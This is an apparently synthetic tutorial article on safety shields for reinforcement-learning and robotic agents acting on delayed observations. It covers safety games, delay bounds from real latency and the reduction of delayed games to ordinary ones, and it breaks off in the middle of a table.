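# Safety shields for agents acting on delayed observations

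## What a safety shield does, and why old observations break it

A safety shield is a program that sits between an agent and its environment and lets only safe actions through. The agent can be a robot's controller, a driving program or a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Engineers compute the shield before the agent starts work, using a model of how the environment can react and a formal safety rule, for example that a car never touches a pedestrian. The agent keeps its own goals and way of choosing actions, and the shield interferes only when an action could lead to a violation, immediately or many steps later.

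*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and that penalties for unsafe actions do not rule them out even after training. A shield rules them out however good or bad the agent is, but only to the extent that its model is accurate. If the model leaves out a way for a pedestrian to step into the road, the shield gives no protection against it. The model can still be fairly small. For a delivery drone, it can omit the temperature and the delivery address, since neither affects whether the drone hits something.

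An ordinary shield also depends on seeing the current state of the world. Physical systems rarely allow that, because cameras, processors and radio links take time, and the world changes before a reading arrives. A shield that treats an old reading as current can permit an action that causes an accident.

### The safety game

To compute a shield, engineers turn the model and the rule into a two-player safety game on a finite graph. Each node is a state of the world, and some states are unsafe. In each step, the agent player picks an action and the environment player picks a reaction that the model allows, which together determine the next state. The agent wins only if play goes on forever without reaching an unsafe state.

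The environment player represents everything outside the agent's control, such as other drivers, the wind or a person crossing the room. These need not be hostile, but the game treats them as an opponent because the guarantee has to cover every reaction in the model, including the worst for the agent. The game doesn't use probabilities, so a rare reaction counts as much as a common one. Könighofer and colleagues concede that this can be overly conservative, but defend it for tasks that need an absolute guarantee.

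A very small game is enough to show the construction. A robot keeps a gap g, a whole number, to a person. In each step the robot either advances, which shrinks the gap by 1, or retreats, which widens it by 1. The person then closes the gap by 0 or 1. A gap of 0 or less is a collision. To keep the graph finite, count every gap above 20 as 20. (The robot moves first here. Some authors let the environment move first in each step, which changes the bookkeeping but not the method.)

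A strategy specifies which actions the agent may take in each situation, and it is winning if no play that follows it reaches an unsafe state. "Always retreat" is a winning strategy for the robot from any gap of at least 1, because each retreat widens the gap by 1 and the person closes it by at most 1. But it is useless, because the robot never gets any work done near the person. A good shield forbids as little as possible. To build one, engineers need the exact set of states from which the agent can no longer be sure of staying safe.

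### Working backwards from the unsafe states

A controller can lose the ability to guarantee safety well before anything visibly goes wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and fill the tank to its limit. A check that covered only the next second would allow the valve to open, and the controller would then have to leave it open for three seconds.

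The standard algorithm finds all such states by working backwards. Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, write it as a growing sequence of sets. It starts with E₀ = U, where U is the set of unsafe states. Each round then adds the states from which the environment can force play into the set so far:

Eᵢ₊₁ = Eᵢ ∪ {s : the environment moves at s, and some move leads into Eᵢ} ∪ {s : the agent moves at s, and every action leads into Eᵢ}

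A state where the environment moves is lost if any move leads into the lost set, while a state where the agent moves is lost only if every action does. Because the graph is finite, the set eventually reaches a fixed point, and it then contains every state from which the environment can force a violation. The remaining states form the winning region. From each of them, the agent has at least one action that keeps play inside the region whatever the environment does, so it can stay there forever. The computation takes time linear in the size of the graph.

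Könighofer and colleagues run this algorithm on a drone that flies between buildings on a grid, where a southwest wind can push the drone northeast when it tries to move north or east. One empty cell is so close to a building that the wind can push the drone into the building on either move. The first round removes that cell, and later rounds remove cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

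In the gap game, the graph has positions where the robot moves next and positions where the person moves next. A person about to move at gap 1 can close it to 0, so the first round adds that position to the lost set. The second round would add any robot position where both actions lead to a lost position. There are none, because retreating from any gap of 1 or more leaves a gap of at least 2 when the person moves. The computation stops there, and the robot can stay safe from every gap of 1 or more when it moves next.

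If the person is slightly faster and can close the gap by up to 2, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. A person about to move at gap 2 can cause a collision, so a robot at gap 1 is lost whether it advances or retreats. A person about to move at gap 3 can then force the gap to 1, so gap 2 is also lost for the robot. By the same argument, gaps 3 to 20 are lost in turn. Könighofer and colleagues write that the practical way out in such cases is to lower the safety requirement, if the task allows it.

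### The most permissive safe behaviour

The shield permits an action exactly when every possible reaction to it keeps play in the winning region. This rule is the maximally permissive strategy, the winning strategy that permits every action contained in any winning strategy. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, recalls the classical result that a safety game with a winning strategy has exactly one maximally permissive strategy, and that this strategy depends only on the current state. The time to compute it grows at most in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions.

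For the robot, the rule comes out as follows.

| Gap at the start of the step | Advance | Retreat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | forbidden (collision at once) | permitted (leaves 1 or 2) |
| 2 | forbidden (leaves 0 or 1) | permitted (leaves 2 or 3) |
| 3 | permitted (leaves 1 or 2) | permitted (leaves 3 or 4) |

Larger gaps work like gap 3. Retreating is safe whenever g ≥ 1. Advancing is safe only if g ≥ 3, because the robot and the person together can shrink the gap by 2, and at least 1 must remain.

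At gap 2 the shield forbids an advance even though the person might stand still, in which case the gap would shrink to 1 without a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, a violation could follow whatever the agent did next. Cano Córdoba shows that an earlier definition of minimal interference would require a shield to allow a run that stayed safe only because the environment happened not to cause a violation. His own definition instead compares a shield with other correct shields, and by that standard the maximally permissive strategy interferes as little as possible.

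### Before or after the agent's choice

Engineers can attach the same strategy to an agent in two places. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. At gap 2 the robot's list contains only "retreat". A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe, so at gap 2 it changes "advance" to "retreat". Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding.

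A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the agent, but the agent must be able to accept a list of which actions are allowed. Several common learning algorithms have versions that take forbidden actions as an extra input. A post-shield works even with an agent that can't be modified and wasn't built with a shield in mind, but the post-shield's designer must choose which safe action replaces an unsafe one. The robot at gap 2 has only one safe action available, while larger tasks often have several.

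Könighofer and colleagues tested a pre-shield on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package while avoiding buildings and a second drone, which they modeled as actively trying to collide. They trained agents with and without the shield and averaged the results over five runs. The shielded agent never collided, while the unshielded agent collided many times in training before it learned to keep clear. The shielded agent also reached a similar reward in much less time. This is good evidence that the method works as the theory predicts when the theory's assumptions hold. The test took place in a grid world, though, where the shield had the exact position of both drones at every step.

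### What a stale reading does

The maximally permissive strategy depends only on the current state. This makes it simple to use, but as Chen and colleagues point out, the controller must then see the current state and react to it immediately.

Suppose the robot's readings arrive one step late, but the shield still applies the table above to them. The latest reading is a gap of 4, so the shield permits an advance. Since that measurement, the robot has advanced once and the person may have moved 1 closer, so the true gap may be 2. If it is, the robot's next advance reduces the gap to 1, and another step by the person reduces it to 0.

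A longer approach shows how late the warning comes. The person keeps walking towards the robot, which advances whenever the shield permits.

| Step | True gap | Gap the shield reads | Does the shield permit an advance? | Is an advance safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0 (collision) | 2 | no | too late |

The shield forbids the advance one step too late. The model describes the person correctly, the solution of the game is right, and the sensor measured the gap accurately, but the shield applied the right answer for an earlier state to the current one.

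A wider safety margin would prevent this collision, but it would also forbid some safe advances. If the shield permitted an advance only at readings of 5 or more, the true gap would always be at least 3 when the robot advanced. But suppose the robot has retreated since the reading of 4. The true gap is then 4 or 5, so an advance is safe, yet the shield would forbid it. Whether an advance is safe at a given reading depends on what the robot has done since, so a less restrictive shield has to account for the actions whose results it has not yet observed.

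The person's movement adds uncertainty that a record of the robot's own actions cannot remove. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty for a car that detects a pedestrian. The pedestrian may have moved between sensing and acting, so the car needs actions that are safe for every position the pedestrian could have reached. The range of those positions depends on the delay and on how fast the designers assume a pedestrian can move. In the game between agent and environment, delay weakens only the agent, which has to find actions that work for several possible states at once.

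Research on shields and research on delayed games began separately. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for reactive systems, which continually respond to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in a 2018 conference paper. That same year, Chen and colleagues published the first version of their algorithm for solving safety games under delay, designed for controllers in general. In 2023, Cano Córdoba and colleagues combined the two lines of research to build delay-resilient shields, which guarantee safety as long as the delay does not exceed a known maximum.

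## Turning real latency into a delay bound

Before engineers can compute a delay-resilient shield, they need the delay d, the number of steps between the newest observed state and the state in which the chosen action takes effect. To find d, they add up the latencies in milliseconds, establish the largest possible total, and convert it into steps of the game.

### Why only the total matters

Latency builds up along the path from the world to the agent and back. A sensor takes time to produce a reading, and software takes time to interpret it, especially if it has to find obstacles in camera images. Messages may cross a network in both directions, and a motor or brake takes time to respond to a command. Chen and colleagues mention a less obvious source in cooperative driving, where cars exchange data by radio. Protocols limit how often a car may send certain messages, so information about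 another car can be late even on a fast link.

How the delay is split between observations and commands makes no difference to the game. Suppose observations take two steps to arrive and commands take one step to have an effect. The agent learns the state of step 10 at step 12, and the action it then chooses takes effect at step 13. If observations arrived at once and commands took three steps, the agent would choose at step 10, and its action would again take effect at step 13. Either way, the action at step 13 depends on the state at step 10 and on the three pending actions for steps 10, 11 and 12.

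Chen and colleagues state this for any split. If observations take n moves to arrive and commands take m moves to have an effect, the reaction to the state at time t takes effect at time t + n + 1 + m. The 1 is the controller's own move, which the game includes even without delay. Any other split with the same n + m produces the same events at the environment, so a strategy that wins under one split wins under the others. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same fact to merge the delays of observing, choosing and executing into one.

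No observation can influence the first d actions, so designers have to choose them in advance. Chen and colleagues make these opening actions part of the strategy. Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali built shields for robots that a remote server controls over Wi-Fi. In *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (2023), they use a neutral opening action, which for their small test car is a speed of 0 metres per second.

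### Finding the largest latency

Engineers can measure most of the delay with timestamps. In the system of Narasimhan and colleagues, the robot stamps each observation, and the server copies the stamp onto the command it sends back. When the command arrives, the robot subtracts the stamp from the current time. The difference includes transmission in both directions and all processing on the server, and measuring it requires only the robot's own clock. It excludes the motor's response time and any delay before the robot applied the stamp, so engineers have to add those separately.

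Purves and Liò (2026) measured the round-trip time from observation to action over 1,000 steps in *CALF*, a framework for training agents under realistic network conditions. The simulated environment ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, and a desktop computer helped with control in the networked cases.

| Connection | Median latency | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None (everything on the Raspberry Pi) | 5.2 ms | 9.8 ms |
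| Ethernet cable | 8.7 ms | 14.3 ms |
| Wi-Fi | 34.5 ms | 68.2 ms |
| Wi-Fi with added delay and loss | 82.1 ms | 152.7 ms |

Neither column gives a usable delay bound. One round trip in twenty is slower than the 95th percentile, so at 50 round trips per second, delays would exceed that bound two or three times every second. The slowest of 1,000 measurements is not a bound either, because a later round trip could be slower.

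For software inside a vehicle, engineers can calculate a delay bound from the schedule. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024), on a widely used software framework for robots, describes a typical method, which adds up the periods and worst-case response times of all the tasks in a chain of periodic tasks. The periods are included because new data may arrive just after a task has read its input and then have to wait for the task's next run.

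Simulating a system with every task at its slowest can underestimate its maximum reaction time. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example in which three tasks share a processor. One samples a sensor, one uses the samples, and one is unrelated to both. With every task at its slowest, the system takes at most 8 time units to react to an outside event. If the unrelated task finishes early, the maximum rises to 12, because the task that uses the samples starts sooner, misses a sample that is not ready yet, and picks it up only in its next period. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by fixing in advance which run of one task reads which output of another. With that change, simulating every task at its slowest gives the exact maximum.

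### From milliseconds to steps

Let L be the largest total latency and Δt the length of a step. Then

d = ⌈L / Δt⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Rounding down would let the shield assume that an action takes effect earlier than it may.

A robot controlled by a nearby computer might have these worst-case delays, which are invented but plausible: 50 ms until the camera takes its next picture, 20 ms to read it out, 70 ms to send it, 90 ms to find people in it, 10 ms to choose and check an action, 70 ms to send the command back, and 120 ms for the brakes to respond. The total is 430 ms. At each step the robot can accelerate, brake or coast, so with a delay of d steps there are 3ᵈ possible sequences of pending actions.

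| Step length | 430 ms in steps | Delay d | Latency the shield allows for | Sequences of pending actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 0.86 | 1 | 500 ms | 3 |
| 250 ms | 1.72 | 2 | 500 ms | 9 |
| 200 ms | 2.15 | 3 | 600 ms | 27 |
| 100 ms | 4.3 | 5 | 500 ms | 243 |
| 50 ms | 8.6 | 9 | 450 ms | 19,683 |

Short enough steps match the real latency more closely, but they make the game much larger. In a car-following model by Narasimhan and colleagues, each extra step of constant delay multiplies the number of states by five, from 484 without delay to 60,500 at three steps. The basic model may also need a finer grid. In their driving tests, Cano Córdoba and colleagues use steps of 0.5 seconds, round speeds to whole metres per second, and let cars accelerate at 2 m/s², so one step of acceleration changes the speed by exactly one grid unit. With steps of 50 ms, the change would be a tenth of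 a unit, and the speed grid would have to be ten times finer.

With longer steps, however, the agent can change its action less often, and the environment can change more between actions. In the same tests, a pedestrian can move 1 metre per step.

Because of the rounding, a small engineering change can reduce d by a whole step or leave it unchanged. If the camera took its picture exactly at the start of each step, the first 50 ms would disappear and the total would fall to 380 ms. This would lower d from 3 to 2 with 200 ms steps, but d would stay at 1 with 500 ms steps.

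### Two ways of counting

Papers on delayed games use the symbol δ for different units. Chen and colleagues count single moves, so the agent's action and the environment's reaction are two moves. Cano Córdoba and colleagues count whole steps, so their δ equals d, the number of pending actions. Halving Chen and colleagues' δ and rounding up gives d.

| δ in single moves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
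|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay d in steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

An odd δ is exactly as hard for the agent as the next even number. At δ = 1, the agent has not yet seen the environment's latest reaction. At δ = 2, it also has not seen the result of its own action just before that reaction, but it can work out the missing state because it knows which action it chose and, in this model, an action has only one possible result. Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2023), in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*, consider only even δ and require δ/2 opening actions.

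Mistaking δ for a number of steps can be dangerous. In one game that Chen and colleagues solve, a robot has to avoid a child in a small room, and it can guarantee safety up to δ = 2 but not at δ = 3. A reader who made this mistake would conclude that the robot can cope with two steps of delay, when it can cope with only one.

### Early, disordered and lost messages

Real delays vary from message to message, and a later observation can arrive before an earlier one. A constant delay equal to the maximum still covers these cases. Chen and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that the agent has a winning strategy when observations arrive in any order, each at most d steps late, if and only if it has one when every observation arrives exactly d steps late.

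A strategy that works for every delay of at most d steps also works for a constant delay of d steps, because constant delay is one of the cases it covers. Conversely, a strategy for a constant delay of d steps also works when delays vary up to d, provided the controller buffers each early observation until it is d steps old. The strategy then receives exactly the inputs it expects. The example below uses a maximum delay of three steps.

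| State observed at step | Message arrives at step | Actual delay | Buffer releases it at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 13 |
| 11 | 14 | 3 | 14 |
| 12 | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| 13 | 14 | 1 | 16 |

The observation from step 12 arrives before the one from step 11, but the buffer can restore the order, only because each observation carries a timestamp. Commands can likewise be stamped with the step in which they should take effect and buffered at the motor.

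Holding messages back preserves the guarantee but wastes information. At step 13, the shield in the table uses the state of step 10, although it already has the state of step 12. Lee and colleagues tried the same method on learning agents in simulated movement tasks, with random delays of up to 5, 10 or 20 steps. The agents performed almost exactly as well as agents under a constant delay equal to the maximum, so messages that arrived early did not help them.

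Lost messages need a different argument, since a buffer cannot release a message that never arrived. Proposition 2 of Chen and colleagues shows that the agent has a winning strategy when it always has some observation at most d steps old at its turn, if and only if it has one under a constant delay of d steps. A strategy that wins in the first case also wins under the constant delay, because an observation exactly d steps old meets the condition. For the other direction, the agent prepares strategies for every delay from 0 to d and uses the one that matches the age of its newest observation. Whenever an observation arrives, it also computes spare actions for the next d steps, in case nothing newer comes. To protect against lost commands, it can send these spare actions with each command for the receiver to store.

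The strategies for short delays need an extra restriction. Suppose a robot enters a junction where it must go left if a person steps right and right if the person steps left. Entering is safe if the next observation is current, but not if it is a step late. Chen and colleagues therefore limit every short-delay strategy to states from which the agent can still win at the full delay d.

Using fresh observations in this way lets a shield permit more actions. Suppose the maximum delay in the gap game is two steps, and the robot has advanced twice since a reading of 6. The gap is now between 2 and 4, so the shield must forbid another advance. But if a reading of 5 from one step ago has arrived early, the gap can only be 3 or 4, and another advance is safe.

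Theorem 4 combines the two propositions. For any even δ, the agent can win in all three of these settings or in none: a constant delay of δ, timestamped messages that arrive in any order with a maximum delay of δ, and at least one observation no older than δ at every turn. A whole number of steps corresponds to an even δ, so the restriction doesn't affect a designer who counts in steps.

Chen and colleagues also describe the third setting in terms of the network, as up to d lost messages in a row and delays of up to d steps for the rest. If both happen together, the newest observation can be more than d steps old. For example, suppose d is 1 and the sensor sends one message per step. If the network loses the message from step 1 and delivers the one from step 2 a step late, the newest observation available at step 2 is from step 0, so it is two steps old. The theorem still holds if d bounds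 the observation's age, but to get that bound, a designer has to add the longest run of losses to the largest delay.

### Beyond the bound

The guarantee ends as soon as the newest observation is more than d steps old, either because a message was too slow or because too many in a row were lost. This is hard to rule out on a wireless link. Purves and Liò model poor Wi-Fi with a 10% chance of losing each message, independently of the others. At 50 messages per second, three losses in a row then occur about every 20 seconds, and six in a row about every five and a half hours. A larger d makes violations of this limit rarer, but no finite d excludes them. Designers can accept a small probability of failure and calculate it from a model of the delays, or they can plan for what happens after a violation.

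Faulty timestamps can hide delays that exceed the bound. If the sensor's clock runs up to 20 ms ahead of the shield's, a reading can be up to 20 ms older than it appears, so engineers should add that error to L before rounding. A timestamp applied when the message arrives, instead of when the sensor takes the reading, leaves out all the latency before arrival. To be safe, the shield should treat a message without a timestamp as lost. Sequence numbers can replace timestamps if the sensor sends exactly one message per step.

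When observations stop, the system needs a fallback action. Purves and Liò list one standard method from networked control, in which the motor keeps executing the last command. This helps with short gaps, but a car whose last command was to accelerate would keep accelerating. They also describe drones that switch to autonomous operation without a reliable connection. That works only if the drone's own sensors and software can keep it safe.

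An emergency stop can also fail. Suppose the robot in the gap game could also stand still. If it loses its sensor at a gap of 1 and stops, the person can walk into it on the next move. If it retreats instead, it stays safe forever without any further observation, so retreating is a verified fallback in this game.

The same check works for other models. Engineers compute the set of states from which the fallback stays safe whatever the environment does, and mark all other states as unsafe before they solve the delayed game. The resulting shield keeps the system in states where the fallback will work, but forbids more actions in normal operation. The robot also has to start the fallback itself, since a remote command might never arrive.

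The guarantees of Chen and colleagues, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, and Narasimhan and colleagues do not cover this step, so a designer who adds a fallback to one of their systems must verify it separately.

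## Reducing the delayed game to an ordinary game

Once engineers know the delay d, they can turn the delayed game into an ordinary safety game, in which the agent knows the exact state before every action. They do this by adding the pending actions to the state. The backward computation for ordinary games then works unchanged, although the new game can be much larger than the original.

### Why the last observation is not enough

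Without delay, an agent that can win a safety game can win it with a rule that depends only on the current state. Under delay, a rule that depends only on the last observed state can lose a game that a rule with a little memory would win. Chen and colleagues show this with a game that has three positions and two actions, a and b, and starts at c₁.

| Position | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
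| c₁ | leads to c₂ | leads to c₃ |
| c₂ | leads to c₁ or c₃ | leads to an unsafe state |
| c₃ | leads to an unsafe state | leads to c₁ or c₂ |

Where the table gives two positions, the environment chooses between them. Without delay, the agent can win easily by playing a at c₂, b at c₃ and either action at c₁.

Now suppose that observations arrive one step late and that the agent's rule assigns one action to each reading. If the reading is c₂, the agent must have played a there, so it is now at c₁ or c₃. Only b is safe at c₃, so the rule has to answer c₂ with b. By the same argument, it has to answer c₃ with a. If the reading is c₁, the agent is now at c₂ or c₃, depending on which action it played at c₁. It needs a in one case and b in the other, so any fixed answer is sometimes wrong. If the rule answers c₁ with a, the environment can win like this:

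| Step | Position | Reading | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c₁ | none yet | a (opening action) | c₂ |
| 2 | c₂ | c₁ | a | the environment chooses c₁ |
| 3 | c₁ | c₂ | b | c₃ |
| 4 | c₃ | c₁ | a | unsafe state |

Opening with b would lose sooner, at step 2. A rule that selects b when the agent observes c₁ fails in the same way, with c₂ and c₃ swapped.

An agent that remembers its pending action can win. When the reading is c₁, the agent repeats the pending action, which is a if the agent is now at c₂ and b if it is now at c₃. It responds to the other two readings as before.

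Fränzle and colleagues win the same game without storing the pending action, because their controller can infer it from older observations. If play reached c₁ from c₂, for example, the controller must have answered the reading c₂ with b, so b is the pending action. The inference works because their strategy fixes a single action for each history. A shield often permits several actions, so it has to record which one the agent chooses. If a post-shield replaces that action, it must record the replacement, since that is what reaches the environment.

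### Adding a queue to the game

The effect of a delay does not depend on how it is split between observations and commands, so the construction puts all of it on the command side. The agent then sees the current state at once, but each action waits in a queue behind d earlier ones. A state of the new game is a pair (s, a₁…a_d), where s is a state of the original game and a₁ is the oldest action in the queue. In a real system with late observations, the same pair is the information state, where s is the last observed state and the queue contains the pending actions.

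Lemma 2 of Chen and colleagues defines the new game. Besides the pairs, it has an extra starting state and one loading state for each possible initial queue. Play proceeds as follows:

1. In the extra starting state, the agent fills the queue with d opening actions.
2. The environment makes a single dummy move, which leads to (s₀, a₁…a_d), where s₀ is the starting state of the original game.
3. When it is the agent's turn at (s, a₁…a_d), the agent picks a new action a. The game executes the oldest action a₁, which changes s to s′, and a joins the end of the queue. The new state is (s′, a₂…a_d a).
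4. When it is the environment's turn, it makes any move that the original game allows from s′. The queue stays the same, and play returns to point 3.

A pair is unsafe if its s is unsafe in the original game, whatever the queue contains.

In the three-position game with one step of delay, the pair (c₂, b) is not unsafe, since c₂ is a safe position. But the game is about to execute b there, and no new action can prevent that. The backward computation therefore adds (c₂, b) to the lost set. Solving the whole game gives these permitted actions:

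| Last observed position | Pending action | Permitted next action |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | a | a |
| c₁ | b | b |
| c₂ | a | b |
| c₃ | b | a |
| c₂ | b | none (lost) |
| c₃ | a | none (lost) |

In some games, an action may no longer be possible when it is due, such as a move into a cell that contains a wall. Chen and colleagues count a strategy as winning only if it avoids this. The backward computation enforces this requirement automatically, because a pair whose oldest action is impossible has no next state. The condition that every choice leads into the lost set is then trivially true, so the pair is counted as lost.

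In this version, the agent fills the whole queue at once. Cano Córdoba instead adds states for partly filled queues, so the agent can choose its opening actions one at a time. This suits a shield because it can then offer a choice at each step. For example, if the gap game starts at a known gap of 4 with two steps of delay, the shield only has to prevent two opening advances in a row, which could reduce the gap to 0. The third action also has to be chosen without any new information about the person, because the first observation to arrive is the starting gap, which the shield already knew. Fränzle and colleagues point out that, in general, the first d + 1 actions cannot depend on anything the environment does.

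### Why the two games are equivalent

The agent can win the new game exactly when it can win the original game under a delay of d steps. To prove this, one translates a strategy for either game into a strategy for the other that produces the same sequence of original states.

Suppose the agent has a winning strategy under delay. In the new game, it loads the opening actions of that strategy into the queue. From then on, at each pair (s, a₁…a_d), it adds the action that the delayed strategy would choose after observing s. The game executes this action d steps later, when it would have taken effect under delay.

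Conversely, suppose the agent has a winning strategy for the new game. In the delayed game, it first plays the actions in the loaded queue. Each time an observation s arrives, it combines s with its pending actions and sends the action that the new game's strategy would add to the queue. Both plays again visit the same original states, and safety depends only on those states, so the delayed play is safe exactly when the play in the new game is safe.

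The current state is all a strategy needs in an ordinary safety game, so because of the equivalence, a shield under delay has to remember only the information state and can ignore older observations. If the agent can win the new game, the game also has a maximally permissive strategy. Cano Córdoba proves that a shield built from this strategy interferes no more than any other correct shield with the same delayed information.

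The equivalence holds only for the agent. An opponent in the new game could see what is in the queue, which a real environment cannot do, so in some delayed games neither player can be sure of winning.

### Predicting the current state

The solved game shows which actions are safe, but not where the system might be. To find that out, engineers compute the predicted state set, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the forward set. They start with the last observed state and apply the pending actions in order:

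F₀ = {s}

Fᵢ = all states that can follow when the agent plays aᵢ in some state of Fᵢ₋₁ and the environment reacts

The last set, F_d, contains every state the system could be in now.

Cano Córdoba gives an example with a robot on a grid. After each of the robot's moves, the environment can push it one cell in any direction or leave it where it is. The delay is one step, the last observed cell is (2, 5), and the pending action is "up". Without a push the robot would now be at (2, 6), but it could also be in any of the four neighbouring cells, so the predicted set has five cells. To check the action "right", the shield applies it to all five cells and allows for another push. This gives the 13 cells within two moves of (3, 6). The forbidden cells, (4, 4) and (6, 7), are not among them, so "right" is safe.

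An action is safe under delay only if it is safe without delay in every predicted state. If it were unsafe in one of them, the environment could force a violation from that state even if the agent had perfect information.

An action can pass this test and still leave the agent with no safe choice later. This happens in the three-position game with two steps of delay when the last observed position is c₁ and both pending actions are a. The first a must have led to c₂, and the second led to c₁ or c₃, so the predicted set is {c₁, c₃}. Without delay, b is safe in both positions. But after b, the agent could be at c₁, c₂ or c₃. The next observation will be c₂, which the agent can already infer, so it does not narrow down these possibilities. The agent then has no safe action, because c₂ requires a and c₃ requires b. The backward computation detects this dead end because it accounts for steps beyond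 the next action.

The test is enough if some action is safe in every winning state of the delay-free game. Any action that passes the test keeps the agent in a winning state, and from there the agent can repeat the always-safe action forever without another observation. Engineers do not have to build the larger game in such cases, because the shield can compute the predicted set during operation and look up each predicted state in the delay-free table.

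### The gap game under delay

The gap game is one of these cases, because retreating is safe from every gap of 1 or more. Count each pending advance as −1 and each pending retreat as +1, and let P be their sum. If the last observed gap is g, the robot's own actions have changed it to g + P. During the same d steps, the person may have closed the gap by anything from 0 to d. The predicted set is therefore

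{g + P − d, …, g + P}.

An advance is safe without delay from a gap of 3 or more, so under delay it is safe only if g + P − d ≥ 3. (Counting gaps above 20 as 20 can only remove values from the top of the set, so it doesn't affect this test.)

With one step of delay, the robot may therefore advance at readings of 5 or more if its pending action is an advance, and at readings of 3 or more if it is a retreat.

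With two steps of delay and a reading of 6, there are four possible queues:

| Pending actions | P | Predicted gaps | Advance | Smallest reading that permits an advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| advance, advance | −2 | 2, 3, 4 | forbidden | 7 |
| advance, retreat | 0 | 4, 5, 6 | permitted | 5 |
| retreat, advance | 0 | 4, 5, 6 | permitted | 5 |
| retreat, retreat | +2 | 6, 7, 8 | permitted | 3 |

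A shield that kept no record of the pending actions would always have to assume two advances, so it would forbid advancing at every reading below 7. This limit would rise by 2 for each step of delay. A shield that keeps the record can leave the limit at 3 as long as the robot has only been retreating.

The delayed shield also prevents the collision that occurred when a shield treated old readings as current. As before, the person keeps walking towards the robot, the robot advances whenever the shield allows it, and readings arrive one step late.

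| Step | True gap | Reading | Pending action | Predicted gaps | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | advance | 6, 7 | permitted |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | advance | 4, 5 | permitted |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | advance | 2, 3 | forbidden |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | retreat | 2, 3 | forbidden |

At step 3 the robot retreats instead, and the gap stays at 2 for as long as the person keeps coming.

### When information states can share an entry

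In the table of four queues, "advance, retreat" and "retreat, advance" have the same predicted set and the same permitted actions. Storing one entry for all information states with the same predicted set would save space. With one step of delay, this is always correct, because the next observation will show which predicted state was true, so two information states with the same predicted set have the same future.

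With two or more steps of delay, it can go wrong. Suppose the delay is two steps and a cart that cannot stop is driving towards a fork. The environment chooses which of the two lanes a gate will close. The cart drives straight until step 13, when it has to steer left or right. The gate has a visible countdown, so the state observed at step 10 shows whether the gate will close during step 10 or step 11.

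| | Gate closes during step 10 | Gate closes during step 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states at step 12 | left lane closed, or right lane closed | left lane closed, or right lane closed |
| Newest observation at step 13 (the state of step 11) | shows which lane is closed | shows both lanes open |
| Safe choice at step 13 | the open lane | none |

At step 12 the two information states have identical predicted sets, but the cart can stay safe only if the gate closes early. If it closes late, the observation showing the closed lane doesn't arrive until step 14. The predicted set describes what the agent knows now but leaves out what it will learn from its next observations. A solver that merged the two states would have to treat both as lost, which is safe but unnecessarily strict, or both as winnable, which could cause a crash.

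Merging two information states loses nothing if they also match in what can follow. For every new action, each information state that can follow one must have an equivalent that can follow the other. Computer scientists call this relation bisimulation.

The gap game meets this condition as long as the gap stays below the cap of 20. Let m = g + P. Suppose the oldest pending action changes the gap by x, the new action changes it by y, and the person closes it by w, which is 0 or 1. The next reading is then g + x − w, and the new sum of pending actions is P − x + y. Adding them gives

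m′ = (g + x − w) + (P − x + y) = m + y − w.

The oldest action cancels out, so how m changes depends only on the new action and the person's move. The order of the pending actions therefore does not affect what the robot may do later. To update P, the shield still has to store the individual actions, but only as a short list of d entries.

Such shortcuts are less common when motion has momentum. In the car model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 10.5 metres if it accelerates for one step and then brakes for one, but 9.5 metres if it brakes first. The final speed is the same, but the position depends on the order of the actions, so a shield for this car cannot simply add up the pending actions.

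### How fast the game grows

With |A| actions, a queue of length d can have |A|ᵈ different contents. The new game contains each original state once for every queue, plus one loading state per queue and the extra starting state:

number of states = |S| · |A|ᵈ + |A|ᵈ + 1

Each further step of delay therefore multiplies the size by about |A|. The number of transitions grows at the same rate, because every original transition also appears once per queue.

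Published figures match this count exactly. *What's to Come is Still Unsure?*, by Chen, Fränzle and colleagues, applies the construction to a game in which a robot with nine actions avoids a child in a room of 4 by 5 cells. Without delay, the game has 360 states and 1,326 transitions. With two queued actions there are 81 possible queues, so the formula gives 360 · 81 + 81 + 1 = 29,242 states, as reported. The transitions become 1,326 · 81 = 107,406, and the loading moves and dummy moves add 81 each, giving the reported total of 107,568.

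Much of this growth can be unnecessary. For example, the gap game has two actions and therefore 2ᵈ queues, but the sum P can take only d + 1 values, from −d to d in steps of 2.

| Delay d | Queues | Distinct sums |
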